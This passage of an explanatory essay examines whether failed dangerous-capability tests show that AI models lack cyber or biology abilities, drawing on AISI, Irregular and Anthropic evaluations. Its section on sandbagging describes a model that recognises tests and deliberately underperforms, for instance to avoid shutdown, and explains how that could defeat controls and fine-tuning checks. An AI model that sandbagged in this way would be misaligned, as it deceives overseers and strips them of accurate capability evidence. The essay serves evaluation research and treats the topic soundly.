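4. The developer argues that the test drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker in question could.
5. The developer concludes that the model cannot raise that attacker to the next level of skill. If the same holds for the other attacks on the list, the risk from known kinds of attack is acceptable.

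For new kinds of attack, which nobody can test in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release.

The failed test is only the third step in the argument, and the conclusion is no stronger than the other claims. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as true, and suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. Suppose the argument depends on five claims: that the list of attacks is adequate, the tasks are representative, the score is set correctly, the testers tried hard enough, and the model did not deliberately underperform. If each has a 95% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is about a 77% chance that all five are true. If any claim is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test has not shown that it is.

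Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark consists of challenges in real software and hardware, which the company sorts by expected difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The difficulty ranking was a poor guide to what Sol could do, so its many failures on easy challenges would not have justified assuming that it would fail on the hard ones.

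Developers may also be tempted to choose tasks that their model does badly on, because a good safety result lets them release the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks.

In 2026, the largest developers still use this kind of argument, but they are more reluctant to treat a failed test as conclusive. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber capabilities as "Critical" if the model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model is incapable, much as some security teams refuse to close a finding without positive evidence that it is not exploitable.

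### How larger budgets change the result

The fourth step fails if a determined user can get better results from the model than the testers did, a difference called the elicitation gap. The testers may have used poor prompts, given the model too few tools or stopped it too early. The same mistakes can make an agent miss a particular exploitable flaw.

AISI and Irregular measured the effect of stopping tests too early, as AISI describes in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They gave models released through November 2025 much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular's was 1,000 turns. Older models gained relatively little from the extra budget, but newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount.

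The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The larger budget was not expensive, since AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although reliable results require many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a model goes from 20% to 25% when the budget doubles from 10 to 20 million tokens, a tester should expect about 30% at 40 million. While the success rate is still rising like this, a failure at the budget limit gives little reason to think that the model would fail with a larger budget. A success rate that has levelled off is better evidence that more tokens would not help, at least with that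 harness.

AISI and Irregular also suggest calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. Testing at the budget with the lowest cost per success avoids wasting money, but a well-funded attacker who wants a particular target may be willing to spend much more.

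The study covers only cyber tasks, and AISI mentions results from the research group METR suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software work. AISI also ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the models' effect from the harness's.

Testers can also end up with the wrong version of a model. Some people concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Testers should therefore name the exact version when they report a negative result.

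### If a model fails on purpose

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognised that it was being tested and had a reason to hide an ability, such as avoiding shutdown, it could fail tasks it was able to solve.

If a model were sandbagging, more attempts and larger budgets would not help, because every run would fail for the same reason. Positive controls might not reveal the sandbagging either, since a model that hid only its dangerous abilities could do well on harmless control tasks. Suppose a test would reveal a capability 90% of the time if the model tried, but there is a 5% chance that a capable model would hold back in every run. If the prior probability that the model has the capability is 30%, one failure lowers it to about 6%, and no number of further failures can lower it below about 2%.

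Testers may be able to check for a capability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of successful solutions. This should bring out the ability if the model has it. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could not resist fine-tuning without a sudden, large jump in its capabilities, which developers could look for by tracking how scores rise across a family of models. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on a model that was hiding something.

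They also describe two ways the check could fail. The examples might show a method that does not suit the model, even though the model could succeed with one the testers had not thought of. Or the model might learn the examples without applying them to new tasks. As with an exploit attempt, success is therefore more conclusive than failure. If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, someone with access to its weights could make it do the task, whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. If the model still fails, the testers have stronger evidence than before that it lacks the ability, but not proof. A government with a private collection of flaws might have better training examples than the testers.

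In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Developers now discuss the possibility in detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

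### Zero Energy

A correct result about one model may not hold for the next. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

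AISI's Zero Energy network, unlike its earlier ones, had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The model had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research department, starting from a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run.

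| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

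Sol's failures were evidence about Sol's capabilities, and the later successes act as a positive control because they show that the task was possible. But anyone who had taken the failures as a sign that AI models could not break into a hardened network would soon have been wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, so its success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%, by the exact form of the rule of three applied to successes.

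The token budget mattered here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, the highest in AISI's earlier study, would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises several conditions that also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict ordinary users. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer systems.

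The successes show that, under the same general conditions, the newer models could do something that Sol did not, but they do not show that these models could take over a real company with an alert security team.

Another AISI network, Cooling Tower, is a similar example with smaller numbers. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, after every other model had failed all 10. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, so some earlier models may have been able to complete it occasionally.

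A negative finding can become false when it is summarised too broadly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol had "clear limitations against hardened targets". GPT-6 Astra did much better, but it solved none of the most difficult FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular wrote that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". AISI later found that Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated hardened network, in every completed run. The two findings can both be right, because FrontierCyber tests individual products with their normal defences, while Zero Energy tests a whole network. Irregular's finding therefore does not show that Astra cannot attack hardened systems in general.

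### A trial with 153 novices

Some negative results come from much more careful designs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on the tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

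The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete all three.

How much this rules out depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size. Power corresponds to the sensitivity of an exploit tool. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, and they estimate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They estimate a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

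Suppose someone believed before the trial that there was a 30% chance that AI models double the odds and a 70% chance that they make no difference. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, learning only that it found no significant effect would lower the 30% to about 22%. If the 30% had instead been for a tripling of the odds, it would fall to about 11%.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. The group with AI models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In cell culture, where the difference was largest, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate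 on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners using models from mid-2025, but does not rule out a modest one. It did not test whether the models help experts. Participants did not have to obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project.

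The trial probably also had an elicitation gap. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and specialised tools have appeared since. By December 2026, the main models in the trial were well over a year old.

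### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's decisions about biological risk show how a developer can use failed tests without relying on them alone. Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

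Anthropic has judged, with varying confidence, that several successive models fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it held the judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It did not treat either model as harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases the judgement partly on specific weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 and that had not improved in the new model.

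In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card. In one exercise, teams used the model to produce reports, and graders scored none of them above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, and overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were.

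Other results from the exercise were less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. The teams also had technical problems that may not have come from the model, so a better setup might have produced better reports.

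Mowshowitz, who writes regular commentaries on such documents, agrees with the decision and thinks it unlikely that this modest improvement took the model over the threshold. But Mowshowitz doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance, and asks what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. The answer matters because a top score of 3 is useful evidence if a high feasibility score would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. If no result would have done so, the tests had no sensitivity, and the failure should not have changed anyone's mind.

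The named weaknesses make the judgement easier to check than a bare failure would be, just as an agent's argument that a flaw is unexploitable is easier to check than a log that ends in "failed". Testers can see whether the next model still makes the same mistakes. Anthropic also does not have to rely entirely on the negative result. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable, the generally available version, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

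### A fixed flaw and a family of tasks

The claim that a model lacks a capability is broader than the claim that a flaw is not exploitable. A flaw in a particular version and configuration is one fixed target, whereas a capability such as "attacking hardened networks" covers many targets. Success against one network shows that the model can sometimes do this, but not how often, and failure against 100 does not rule out success against one that nobody tested. Even with the same weights, a model that failed may succeed later if a user adds tools or writes a better harness, and a user can also train it further.

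For both vulnerabilities and models, a safety margin can allow for some of what a test missed. Security teams keep such a margin when they leave a mitigation in place after a failed exploit attempt. For models, Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after the test would not make the model dangerous. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If 30% would be dangerous, a developer who tests with the smaller budget should act when the model reaches 5%.

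Positive controls are as useful for models as for flaws, but developers need more than one kind. A skilled person or a stronger model should be able to solve the tasks, which rules out a broken test as the cause of a failure. The model under test should also succeed on similar tasks it is known to handle, in the same harness and with the same budget. In the biology trial, five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, which showed that the tasks were possible.

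Developers should also treat the result as temporary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that a company maintains until it takes the system out of service. A developer should repeat the tests when it releases a new model and when better tools or methods appear for an old one. Goemans and colleagues would require the developer to show in advance how it will revise its argument and, in an emergency, take the model offline. They note that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

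Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the new result. A software company that wrongly judged a flaw unexploitable can issue a patch, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards or restrict access. A developer that has released the weights cannot recall the copies, so its tests before release need a much larger safety margin to allow for every tool and training method that people may later apply to the model.
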